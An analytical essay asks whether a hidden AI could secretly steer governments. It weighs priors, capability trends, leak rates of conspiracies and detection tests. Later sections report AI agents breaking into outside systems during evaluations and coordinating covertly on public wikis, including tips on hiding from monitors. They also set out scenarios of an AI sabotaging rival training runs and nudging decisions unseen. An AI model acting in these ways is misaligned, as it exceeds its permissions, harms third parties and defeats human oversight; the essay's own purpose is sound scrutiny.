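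In 2001 the science-fiction writer Stephen Baxter proposed a more extreme idea, the "planetarium hypothesis", in which the empty sky is a virtual reality that aliens have built around us. Unlike Descartes' demon, this hypothesis can be tested in principle, because Baxter assumed that the aliens had to obey the laws of physics. He worked out how much energy the illusion would need. A civilisation that controlled the energy of an entire galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing humanity as it is now. But if humans spread across about 100 light years and stayed in touch with one another, no conceivable machine could keep the simulation perfect. People could therefore test the hypothesis by travelling far enough that the aliens could no longer maintain the illusion.

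The same reasoning applies to AI. Faking one document takes little work, but making the fake agree with the printed copy, the minister's diary, the recollections of six officials and the records of a foreign embassy takes much more, and the work grows with each independent source that investigators compare. An AI has to do this work on physical chips that use electricity. If it has any limit, investigators can look for the evidence that would be hardest for it to fake.

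### When the AI could fake everything

The total-concealment version has no such limit, which makes it a sceptical hypothesis. If such a hypothesis were true, everyone's experience would be just as it is, but most of their beliefs would be false. The classic example comes from René Descartes, who in 1641 imagined that a supremely powerful and cunning spirit was devoted to deceiving him, so that the sky, the earth and even his own hands might be illusions. He used this thought experiment to see whether any of his beliefs would survive it.

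An AI that fakes records deceives people less thoroughly than the demon, which could deceive them even about having hands. The AI corrupts only what they read, hear and watch. But people learn almost everything they know about governments in those ways, so in politics the effect would be nearly the same.

The main argument against believing in such an AI is that the belief undermines itself by discrediting the research papers and news reports that made the AI seem possible.

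Schönbaumsfeld makes this argument about conspiracies in general. People suspect a global conspiracy because they know about real ones such as Watergate, but they know about Watergate from newspapers, courts and congressional committees. If a global conspiracy controlled all of those, nobody could be sure that Watergate had happened. Similarly, a square tower can look round from far off, but people know this is an illusion only because they trust what they see up close.

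Schönbaumsfeld also points out that total distrust does not favour any particular culprit. A person who believes Microsoft secretly runs the world cannot rule out that the Freemasons are in charge and have planted the clues about Microsoft. Likewise, if every report about AI might be a forgery, the forger could be an intelligence agency that wants people to fear machines.

A believer can answer that the argument removes the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. An all-deceiving AI might exist even if nobody could have a good reason to think so. The believer can also deny relying on the public record in any objectionable way. They can, without contradiction, start by trusting it, learn from it that machines can forge documents, and conclude that it is less trustworthy than they thought. Similarly, a newspaper article about forged newspaper articles gives its readers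 some reason to doubt what they read in newspapers, including that article.

The reply is fair, but it justifies only doubt about the record. Readers of that article learn that some other articles may be forgeries, but not that one forger wrote them all. To conclude that an AI controls the record, a believer needs evidence about the AI in particular, and if the AI is supposed to conceal everything, that evidence is as suspect as the rest.

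Schönbaumsfeld accepts that no argument could refute global doubt, since it is immune to evidence, but tries to show that it is meaningless. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Schönbaumsfeld argues that doubting one thing requires being sure of others, and that someone who was certain of nothing could not be certain what their own words meant. If so, a theory that fits everything would be meaningless too.

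This argument may work against Descartes' demon, but it seems too strong here. People who wonder whether an AI chose this year's budget can be sure what "budget" means and can easily say what would make their suspicion true. The total-concealment version describes a possible state of affairs, but nobody could have evidence for it.

### Boltzmann brains

Physicists have had a similar argument about their own theories. In a universe that lasted forever, the random motion of particles would occasionally assemble almost anything, including a brain with false memories, which would soon fall apart. Such brains are called Boltzmann brains, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. The chance of one forming at any given time is extremely small, but some theories of the universe allow so much time that Boltzmann brains greatly outnumber ordinary people. A person who accepts such a theory seems forced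 to conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain.

The physicist Sean Carroll argued in 2017 that theories like this are "cognitively unstable", meaning that nobody could be justified in believing them even if they were true. If you were a Boltzmann brain, your memories of telescopes and physics lectures would be products of chance, so you would have no reason to trust the physics that led you to think you were one. Carroll recommended giving these theories very little credence and looking for others that do not have this result, but he did not claim to have proved that he was not a Boltzmann brain.

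Some philosophers object that Carroll has given a reason not to believe that one is a Boltzmann brain, but no evidence that one isn't. They argue that instability only concerns what people can justify, and that nothing guarantees a universe its inhabitants can understand. The best answer is probably that everyone has to start with some prior, and a person who starts with a high prior on being completely deceived cannot learn anything afterwards. That is a reason to start with trust, but it does not prove that the trust is deserved.

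Believers in an all-deceiving AI are in a weaker position than the physicists. Calculations from well-supported theories led the physicists to Boltzmann brains, so they had to find a fault in the theories or accept the result. No well-supported theory about AI implies that people are probably living under one that fakes everything, so people can set the idea aside without giving up anything else they have reason to believe.

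### Concealment with limits and without

The most useful question about a supposed hidden AI is whether there is anything it cannot fake. Its concealment is bounded if there is some evidence it cannot alter, or can alter only by doing something else that people could notice. Otherwise it is unbounded. An AI could be far better than any human at hiding and still have only bounded concealment.

One of Schönbaumsfeld's examples shows why the boundary matters. A person in Russia, where the state controls the television news, hears that the country is conducting only a "special operation" in Ukraine. If that person manages to pick up the BBC World Service and hears a different account, they should take it seriously, and they can do so because the state does not control the BBC. If the state also wrote the BBC's broadcasts, every letter from Ukraine and everything the neighbours said, the person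 would have nothing to compare the news with.

The AI in the running example has limits of this kind, since it can alter a ministry's files but not the printed copies. It might persuade a cleaner to swap the pages, but then the cleaner would know that somebody had asked. It also operates in several countries, so it would have to hide the evidence in all of them.

Even an AI that is now very powerful must once have been weaker. Unlike God, it has a starting date and runs on machines that people built. When it first began altering documents, it would not yet have been able to hide everything, and it would later have had to deal with any evidence it had left.

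Investigators can therefore make progress against bounded concealment, but not against unbounded concealment. An example with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose someone initially gives a 1% probability to an AI secretly ruling, divided among three levels of ability to hide. Investigators then run ten independent searches that cannot produce false alarms, and they find nothing.

| The AI in charge | Credence before | Chance that one search misses it | Credence after one search | Credence after ten |
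|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.60% | 10% | 0.06% | practically 0 |
| Skilled | 0.39% | 60% | 0.24% | 0.002% |
| Able to fake anything | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Any of these | 1% | | 0.31% | 0.012% |

The ten searches cut the total credence to about an eightieth of what it was. Almost all of the drop comes from the AIs with limits, and the AI without limits now accounts for about four-fifths of what remains. As with Warren's disciplined saboteurs, the most capable AI has become more probable only relative to the less capable ones. A thousand more searches would not change its probability of 0.01%. Anyone who thinks that figure is too high or too low has to argue about how probable such an AI was before the searches began.

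## How likely hidden AI rule was before looking for traces

The prior for the running example should rest on what people know about AI and about secrets in general, before anyone compares a briefing with its stored copy. A single guess at that number is hard to defend, so it helps to split the claim into conditions that must all hold:

1. By mid-2025 there was an AI able to steer several governments.
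2. It had aims of its own that lasted for months.
3. It escaped its developers' notice.
4. It gained decisive influence.
5. It chose to stay hidden.

The probability of all five together is:

P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1, 2) × P(4|1 to 3) × P(5|1 to 4)

Each factor is the probability of one condition, given that the earlier ones hold. An ordinary AI model might have a 1% chance of hiding a long scheme from its own engineers. A model clever enough to steer governments would be much better at hiding, so its chance might be 30%. Multiplying by 1% instead of 30% would make the answer thirty times too low.

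The table shows three sets of invented figures:

| Condition, given the ones above it | Sceptical | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able AI by mid-2025 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Lasting aims of its own | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Escaped its developers' notice | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Gained decisive influence | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Chose to stay hidden | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| All five | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 120 |

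The results differ by a factor of more than 30,000, so the multiplication cannot settle what the prior should be, but it does show what a person has to believe to reach a given number. For example, to reach a prior of 10% while keeping the other generous figures, someone would have to think it 62% likely that an AI able to steer governments existed by mid-2025.

### Too many steps

Multiplying probabilities can also make almost any outcome look very unlikely. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. He won the nomination the following year. The stages were not independent, because a candidate who got through the early ones was probably stronger than forecasters had thought.

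A sceptic could do the same to the running example by splitting "gained decisive influence" into ten steps, such as finding out who writes the briefings, getting into their files and learning each minister's habits. If each step had an 80% chance, multiplying them would give about 11% for all ten steps and about 1% for twenty, but these steps would not be independent either.

One protection is to list only conditions that the claim requires. Four of the five above follow from the definition of hidden rule or from the date in the running example. The fifth, that the developers didn't know about the AI, isn't required, because they might have noticed it and kept quiet. That possibility raises the prior a little, by an amount that depends on how well people keep secrets. The AI could also have come from any of several companies or from a secret government project, so the estimated probability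 that it exists has to cover all of them.

### What AI could do in mid-2025

The best-known measure of AI ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's "50% time horizon" as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

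These figures give a rough idea of how far ahead a hidden AI would have had to be. Suppose that steering several governments would take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, which is probably an underestimate. A blog post about METR's work, *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, gives a horizon of nearly two hours for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Getting from two hours to 2,000 takes about ten doublings, which is three years of progress at the latest rate and nearly six at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

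Companies do have stronger models than the ones they sell, but the known delays before release are much shorter than three years. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. A developer with a three-year lead would also have had to hide it from rivals who were hiring the same researchers and buying the same chips.

The lead needed today is smaller. Getting from 27 hours to 2,000 takes about six doublings, or a little under two years at the latest rate. An able AI is more likely to exist as models improve, so the probability that one existed should be higher for a claim that hidden rule began in November 2026 than for a claim that it began in mid-2025. But an AI that started last month has had little time to gain influence. Better models in 2026 are also little evidence that an able AI existed in 2025, except that they show progress can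 be faster than people expected.

Experts have often underestimated that speed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest horizon would be around 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long.

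Errors in the horizons have a limited effect on the lead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but hardly changed the doubling time, so it would add or remove only about four months of the lead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that equal multiples are not always equally hard, since the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But this distortion was mostly below half an hour, and a hidden AI would have had to improve far beyond that.

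A bigger problem is that METR's horizons mostly measure software work, where a test can show at once whether the answer is right. The blog post on METR's work lists features that make a task "messy" and hurt AI more than people, such as irreversible mistakes, limited resources that each attempt uses up, and difficulty telling whether one's actions caused an outcome. Steering a government has all these features. For example, if an AI changes a budget forecast and the minister then cuts spending, it may be hard to tell whether she was already planning to do so.

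Newer tests also show a gap between coding and judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, they are improving, and the best now rank as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, after being clearly below it a year ago.

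Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If a gap as large as OpenAI's applied to steering governments, the hidden AI would have needed about five more doublings of task length, or another year and a half of progress.

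Secret rule would also require far more reliability than a 50% success rate. Suppose an AI altered one briefing a week from mid-2025 until now, about 75 weeks. If it had a 99% chance of escaping notice each time, independently, it would have a 47% chance of going unnoticed for the whole period. If the chance each time were 90%, the chance for the whole period would fall to about 1 in 2,700.

### Foreseeing events and controlling them

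To steer events, an AI would need to predict how people would react to its actions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of AI bots with professional human forecasters on questions about world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Public AI was clearly worse than expert humans at foreseeing events at that time, which is when the AI in the running example was starting to steer them.

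AI forecasters then caught up quickly. De Neufville (2026) changed position in *Tetlock Among the Machines* in August 2026, when bots held half of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. A year earlier, De Neufville had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second.

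Forecasting as well as professionals does not give an AI control over governments, since the professionals don't have it either. Forecasting contests use published questions with clear outcomes, whereas a hidden ruler would have to predict the effects of its own secret interventions. Still, an AI can answer thousands of questions at once, and good forecasts can make money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. That would pay for some lobbying, but not for control of several governments.

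### Aims, notice and hiding

Ability alone does not give an AI political aims. People use most models for separate tasks, and companies replace them often. Cotra notes that Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. An AI that began steering governments in mid-2025 would have had to keep an old copy of itself running or pass its aims to each new model.

The best reason to expect such aims is that developers cannot fully control what training produces. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. The worry, Forbes Australia reported, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. A model that cheats on a test has a goal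 its makers did not intend, though it does not yet have a plan that lasts for months.

Christiano's warning is about the years up to 2029, so it does not raise the prior for a claim that hidden AI rule began in 2025. If anything, it is weak evidence against the running example, because an expert who takes the danger very seriously still describes a takeover as a future event. The evidence is weak because a well-hidden AI would have fooled Christiano too.

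Developers have caught some of their models acting without permission, but other cases may have gone unnoticed. The probability of escaping notice should be higher for an AI able to steer governments than for the models that were caught. The same ability would help it gain influence, but even a brilliant adviser loses some arguments, and the AI would have to win them in several countries and companies at once.

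If an AI had managed all this, it would probably have chosen to stay hidden. People who discovered it could disconnect it or stop trusting its briefings, and either would hinder almost any aim. An AI might reveal itself if it wanted credit or thought people would welcome its rule, but requiring that it stayed hidden still lowers the overall probability less than the other conditions do.

### How long people keep secrets

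If developers did discover the AI and kept quiet, the usual objection would be that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this objection. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, the probability that it has come out after *t* years is:

L = 1 − e^(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

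The term (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that nobody leaks in a year, so the square brackets contain the chance that at least one person does. Grimes treats that chance as the average number of leaks a year and assumes that a single leak ends the conspiracy.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. Grimes counted all 30,000 agency staff as knowing about it, and assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by 2013. That gives a leak rate of 4.09 per million people per year. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials deceived Black men about their syphilis and withheld treatment, gave almost the same rate. The scandal at the FBI's crime laboratory gave a rate about 60 times higher.

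Grimes used the lowest rate, which favours the conspirators. If the moon landing had been faked and all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known, the secret would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years. To keep the chance of exposure below 5% for ten years, a conspiracy could have no more than about 1,250 members.

The original equation was wrong for groups that change in size. It implied that the chance a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time and left the results for groups of constant size unchanged.

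Even for groups of constant size, the formula allows at most one expected leak a year, because the part in square brackets can never exceed 1. A secret known to everyone on Earth would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks instead, with the leak rate scaled to match, and this changes the results a great deal. A plot involving 714,000 drug company employees took 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure in the 2016 paper, while one involving about 887,000 took 45 weeks in the 2021 paper. The choice of unit hardly matters for small groups.

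The most detailed criticism is Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), which objects that three exposed cases may be a biased sample. A leak may also not be enough to expose a conspiracy. The technician Mark Klein said in 2006 that the telephone company AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Snowden produced documents. Hagen also objects that Grimes dated the Tuskegee conspiracy from the 1940s, when penicillin became available, although the deception had begun in 1932.

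Using 40 years for Tuskegee instead of 25 would lower the leak rate to about 2.6 per million. The moon-landing secret would then last about 4.6 years instead of 3.7, still far less than the time since 1969.

Hagen's objection to the headcounts is more serious. Most NASA employees would not have needed to know about a hoax, and Hagen suggests that perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed one. With 300 such people, Grimes's formula gives only a 6% chance of exposure in 50 years. But the same correction should apply to the cases Grimes used to estimate the leak rate. If only 300 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, the leak rate per person was about 100 times higher than Grimes estimated. At that rate, a moon-landing secret shared by 300 people would have had an even chance of coming out within six years.

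Under the model, a small group is unlikely to leak a secret within a short time, so the absence of a leak offers little reassurance. Suppose 50 developers had known since mid-2025 that their AI was steering governments. Grimes's lowest rate gives a 0.03% chance that one of them would have leaked by now, and the rate from the FBI laboratory gives 1.7%. The true chance is probably much higher, because developers who learned that a machine was manipulating their own government would have strong reasons to speak, whereas many NSA staff thought their work protected the country.

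If no human knows, *N* is 0. Anything raised to the power of 0 is 1, so the part in square brackets becomes 1 − 1 = 0, and the probability of exposure is zero however many years pass. Outsiders could still discover a lone AI, and that is the main way it would come to light, but Grimes deliberately left such discovery out of the model. The model therefore has almost no bearing on the running example, and it doesn't support arguments that an AI would have been exposed by now or that it could hide forever.

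### Secrets that lasted

Some large groups have kept secrets for decades. During the Second World War, about 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park in England, where codebreakers read German messages and produced the intelligence known as Ultra. The British public learned about Ultra only in 1974, when a former officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, 10,000 people would have about a 31% chance of keeping a secret for the 29 years after the war, and almost none at the rate from the FBI laboratory.

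Ultra also supports Hagen's point about leaks. A Polish book in 1967 and a French one in 1973 described how Germany's Enigma cipher had been broken, but neither made the story widely known in Britain. Most Bletchley Park staff had seen only a small part of the work, so few could have told the whole story.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, is a closer parallel to the running example. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it. More than 100 governments used its machines, and the two agencies rigged them so they could read many of those governments' messages. Most Crypto AG employees did not know. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, and newspapers later reported suspicions about the machines, but some governments went on buying them. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020, using the CIA's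 internal history.

The case makes it somewhat more plausible that officials in many countries could trust a compromised product for years. It gives less support to the idea that somebody could secretly control their decisions. The spies mostly read messages, which governments could still send as they intended. If an AI rewrote briefings, an official who remembered the original might notice the change.

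People exposed both secrets by writing about them, and a lone AI has no accomplice who could do that. But large organisations protected both secrets with security officers, legal penalties for talking and staff who believed in the work, and an AI acting alone would have none of that help.

In a recent case of secrecy involving AI, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms or describe their methods, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

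The announcement makes it easier to believe that a company could have an AI whose most important abilities are unknown to the public. It also shows why such a secret might not last. Two competitors found weaknesses independently, so neither could count on being the only one to know. An AI that secretly ruled from inside one company would risk discovery each time a rival built a model able to detect what it was doing.

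## What observations would count for or against it

The most direct test of the running example is to compare printed briefings with the files on ministries' computers. No government seems to have published such a comparison, so for now people must rely on less direct signs, such as how rival AI companies are doing and where computing power goes. It helps to say in advance what the claim and its denial each predict, because a determined supporter can explain almost anything afterwards.

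### Rival AIs

An AI that secretly controlled events would have good reason to stop people from building another one. A second AI might expose it, compete with it for chips or want a different future. In the 2022 LessWrong exchange about whether an AI could be behind QAnon, the sceptical commenter treated this as the main test. The sceptic argued that once one team had built an AGI, another would do so within a year or two, so the first AGI would have to act quickly. Anyone who succeeded in stopping people from building AIs would therefore be a prime suspect.

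The commenter who had brought up QAnon replied that sabotage could look like ordinary failure. A rich AI could buy enough hardware to raise prices, or pay leading researchers to work on an approach it knew to be a dead end. It could also convince investors and executives that current methods had stopped working, and the slump that followed would look like the one some critics were already predicting. In the most detailed version of this story, the AI hides copies of itself in cloud computing platforms. The copies look for training runs that might produce a rival, and spoil them while reporting plausible results. The public would notice only that new models were a little disappointing. The sceptic doubted that people could overlook a hidden AI in every powerful computing system for years.

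Sabotage could explain a few disappointing models, but not a long run of good ones. If the running example is true and the AI wants no competitors, progress at most companies should have slowed after mid-2025, whereas without sabotage it should have continued at whatever pace money and ideas allowed. Public models have improved faster since then, and every company still has competitors. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warned that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as the models that had just broken out of OpenAI's test environments.

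A believer can say that progress would have been faster without the sabotage, but nobody can check that unless the believer first says how fast. A better reply is that the AI steers all the leading companies and wants them to compete, because competition leads to more data centres. This is possible, and the running example does include AI companies among the AI's targets. But someone who would have treated a slowdown as a sign of sabotage cannot also treat rapid progress as a sign of control, since at most one of the two results can make the claim more likely.

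Smaller setbacks are harder to interpret. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs after the summer's break-outs. Anthropic, in a September assessment of break-ins by its own models, supported a coordinated approach to controlling the pace of advanced AI development. These events hardly favour either side. An AI trying to hold back rivals might arrange them, so the sceptic's test would cast suspicion on both companies, but people worried about AI would do the same things for the safety reasons the companies gave.

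### Whose aims events serve

One sign of secret AI control would be that the decisions of several governments have leaned, since mid-2025, towards an AI's goals. If no AI is steering them, their decisions should follow the usual mixture of elections, budgets and lobbying. Governments may still lean the same way for ordinary reasons, for example because they face the same crisis or because their officials use the same chatbot to draft advice.

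A motive is easy to find after the fact. If someone considers 20 possible aims, each with a 5% chance of seeming to fit recent events by accident, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the person names one aim beforehand, and an AI with that aim would produce a fit 80% of the time, a fit has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. If the person instead searches all 20 until one fits, the ratio falls to about 1.4, because something would probably have fitted anyway. The 2020 forum post about the pandemic took the second approach, working back from the year's disasters to a plan that could explain them.

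An investigator can avoid this by writing down the aim, the governments and the list of decisions before looking at any results. Judges who do not know the date or the country can then say whether each decision served the aim. The investigator would compare decisions from before and after mid-2025, and the suspected governments with others that the AI has supposedly left alone.

The aim also has to be one that few people share. Building more data centres would not count as evidence, because companies want them too. It would be much stranger if several governments kept paying to run the same outdated model that hardly any of their staff used. Investigators could also test a model by asking it to assess pairs of proposals that differ only in whether they would lead to its replacement. If its advice changed depending on whether it would be replaced, that would be some evidence that it had an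 aim, though not that it had any power to achieve it.

Even a correct list of who gained can mislead. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They took passwords, code and private data, so someone who knew only what they took might have suspected espionage. Most of the models already had the right answers. They had read in public documents that the test also checked how they found each answer, so they kept looking for a more convincing solution. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the intrusion did not raise their scores. Investigators learned why the models did it from their written reasoning and messages, and could not have worked it out from what the models took.

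Nobody seems to have tested governments' decisions in the way described above, so the lack of any reported lean towards an AI's aims is only slight evidence against the running example. It is no evidence at all against a version of the claim in which the AI's aims are beyond human understanding.

### Influence against subtlety

A hidden ruler has to influence decisions enough to change them, but not so much that anyone notices. A story posted on LessWrong shows how this might work. The head of a leading AI company has its models secretly trained to be loyal to him. The models come to run most social media sites, or write their code, and they promote good news about him and bury bad news. They advise almost everyone ambitious, but they give his allies better advice and let his rivals down at crucial moments. A politician close to him wins the presidency in 2028 and makes him a special adviser.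 A person directs these models, but an AI with its own aims could use the same methods.

A critical commenter doubted that such subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of the executive becoming a dictator by more than 10. Multiplying the odds by 10 would raise a 50% chance, as in a close contest, to 91%, but would raise a 1% chance to only about 9%. The commenter gave the example of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which a few years ago probably could not have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate into power even if it had tried. Because people who are losing power tend to look for foul play, the commenter expected that a large shift would require fairly blatant manipulation followed by an enormous cover-up.

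The commenter later corrected part of this argument. They had assumed an AI only somewhat better than humans at politics, but the story's AI comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which the system becomes "wildly superhuman" at politics. The commenter thought manipulation by such an AI would be more likely than not to succeed, and kept the objection only for weaker systems. The factor of 10 was also a guess, and the commenter had little confidence in it.

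The objection to weaker systems is the relevant one for the running example, because public AI in mid-2025 was nowhere near that good. Other readers argued that an AI would not need superhuman political skill if millions of copies worked together and each knew what a particular person wanted. One reader replied that there is much research on nudging large groups but no evidence that an AI can get chosen individuals to take particular actions. Steering a government requires that kind of influence over individuals, since a minister has to sign a particular order.

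Some important decisions are so close that a small push could settle them. One commenter gave the example of the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. The same commenter pointed out that an AI inside a laboratory could influence the company without charming anyone, by biasing experiments so that the results supported whatever it wanted the company to do. Auditors could look for this by repeating some of the experiments without the AI.

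A simple calculation shows how influence and visibility are related. Suppose that, without interference, a government's decisions would go the AI's way half the time. If the AI raises that share by an amount *d*, the excess reaches twice the size of an ordinary chance fluctuation after about this many decisions:

*n* = 1 ÷ *d*²

If an AI raised the share of decisions that go its way from 50% to 52%, it would change one decision in fifty, and investigators would need to examine about 2,500 decisions to detect the effect. They would need about 100 if it raised the share to 60%, and six or seven if it raised the share to 90%, which is closer to what most people would call ruling.

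These figures make detection look easier than it would be, because they assume investigators know what the AI wanted in each case and how often it would have got its way by chance. For real governments they know neither, and a real test would need many more decisions. Still, the calculation shows why believers cannot keep claiming that the influence is smaller to explain why nobody has seen it, since at some point it would be too small to count as control.

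A believer's best reply is that the AI intervenes only at a few turning points, too few for a statistical test to detect. But each intervention would have to be strong, so investigators could concentrate on the briefings, meetings and messages that led to a few surprising decisions.

### Computing, power and money

An AI runs on chips that somebody bought and electricity that somebody supplies. If the running example is true, some of the world's computers are doing work that nobody ordered. Otherwise, companies should be able to match their computing to known jobs, apart from ordinary waste and mistakes.

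Outsiders can check part of this claim. The research group Epoch AI, for example, uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of large data centres. A secret data centre of that size would need land, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, so it would be hard to hide for long.

Outside estimates of what happens inside the buildings are much less reliable. If training a capable model takes 10^26 operations, about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do it in a little over three months. The largest data centres have several times as many chips.

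In that case, a capable AI could hide inside an existing site, where its work would be a small share of the total. Satellite images cannot show what the remaining chips are doing, and most are presumably being used to run experiments and answer customers' questions. A gap in an outsider's estimate is therefore very weak evidence of a hidden AI, but one in a company's own records would be much stronger, especially if electricity bills, chip logs and job lists came from different sources and disagreed.

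Unauthorised activity can also use enough resources to attract attention. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in a service the company used to store software packages. Their heavy use caused an outage on 4 July. Engineers found a security problem and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages, but the people leading the response did not realise that the agents had been working together. The agents had a new message board running by 8 July.

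Money is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an account on a public software site. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the address. It tried several ways to get money for a number and failed, then found an email provider that did not require one. An AI that paid for lobbying in several countries would need far more money, and banks would ask who owned the accounts.

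Believers can say that the AI does not need money or chips of its own, because it gets people to build and pay for what it wants. In the LessWrong exchange about rivals, the sceptic also suspected anyone who caused people to build coal-mining robots, since an AI would want electricity without human help. The other commenter replied that people would find such robots useful anyway. If the AI needs only things that people would buy for themselves, the accounts will balance whether or not a hidden AI exists, so checking them does not test the claim.

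### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026 several companies found that their models had got into other organisations' computers. These cases are the best available evidence of how long AI systems can misbehave before anyone notices.

OpenAI's models first used their message board on 12 May. A team inside the company saw some of this activity in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but its importance did not become clear. The models broke into Hugging Face's servers from 11 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of those servers. They could also read 956 passwords and other secrets inside OpenAI, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it disclosed its part in the break-in two days later.

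The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Within a day of starting, it found three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organisations, the earliest in April. It managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic later realised its search had missed some transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January.

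The testing company Irregular, which had built the exercises in which the Claude models misbehaved, was also running one for Google in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during that exercise by guessing passwords or using ones it had found online. Irregular told the laboratories about the incidents in late July, but Google confirmed its own only on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them. Meta had admitted to a similar break-in by late August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that allowed it to use the internet.

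Outsiders made some of the discoveries. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a mostly abandoned German programming site, as a message board for about two months. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, including tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup. Independent researchers published the story on 4 September. Within hours, Willison (2026) noted hints that other wikis were affected, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the list of sites was growing as more people searched.

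The case closest to the running example involved the Australian government, which revealed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files through a Medicare statistics website. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) dates the incident to June, and *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about it for months.

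| What happened | Date of the event | When somebody traced it to the model | When the public learned of the model's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | August | September |
| Three other Claude models attack three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | By late July | 18 September |
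| OpenAI agents use DseWiki | About two months, including June | By early September | 4 September |
| OpenAI agent reaches Medicare files | June | Months later | 23 September |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July |

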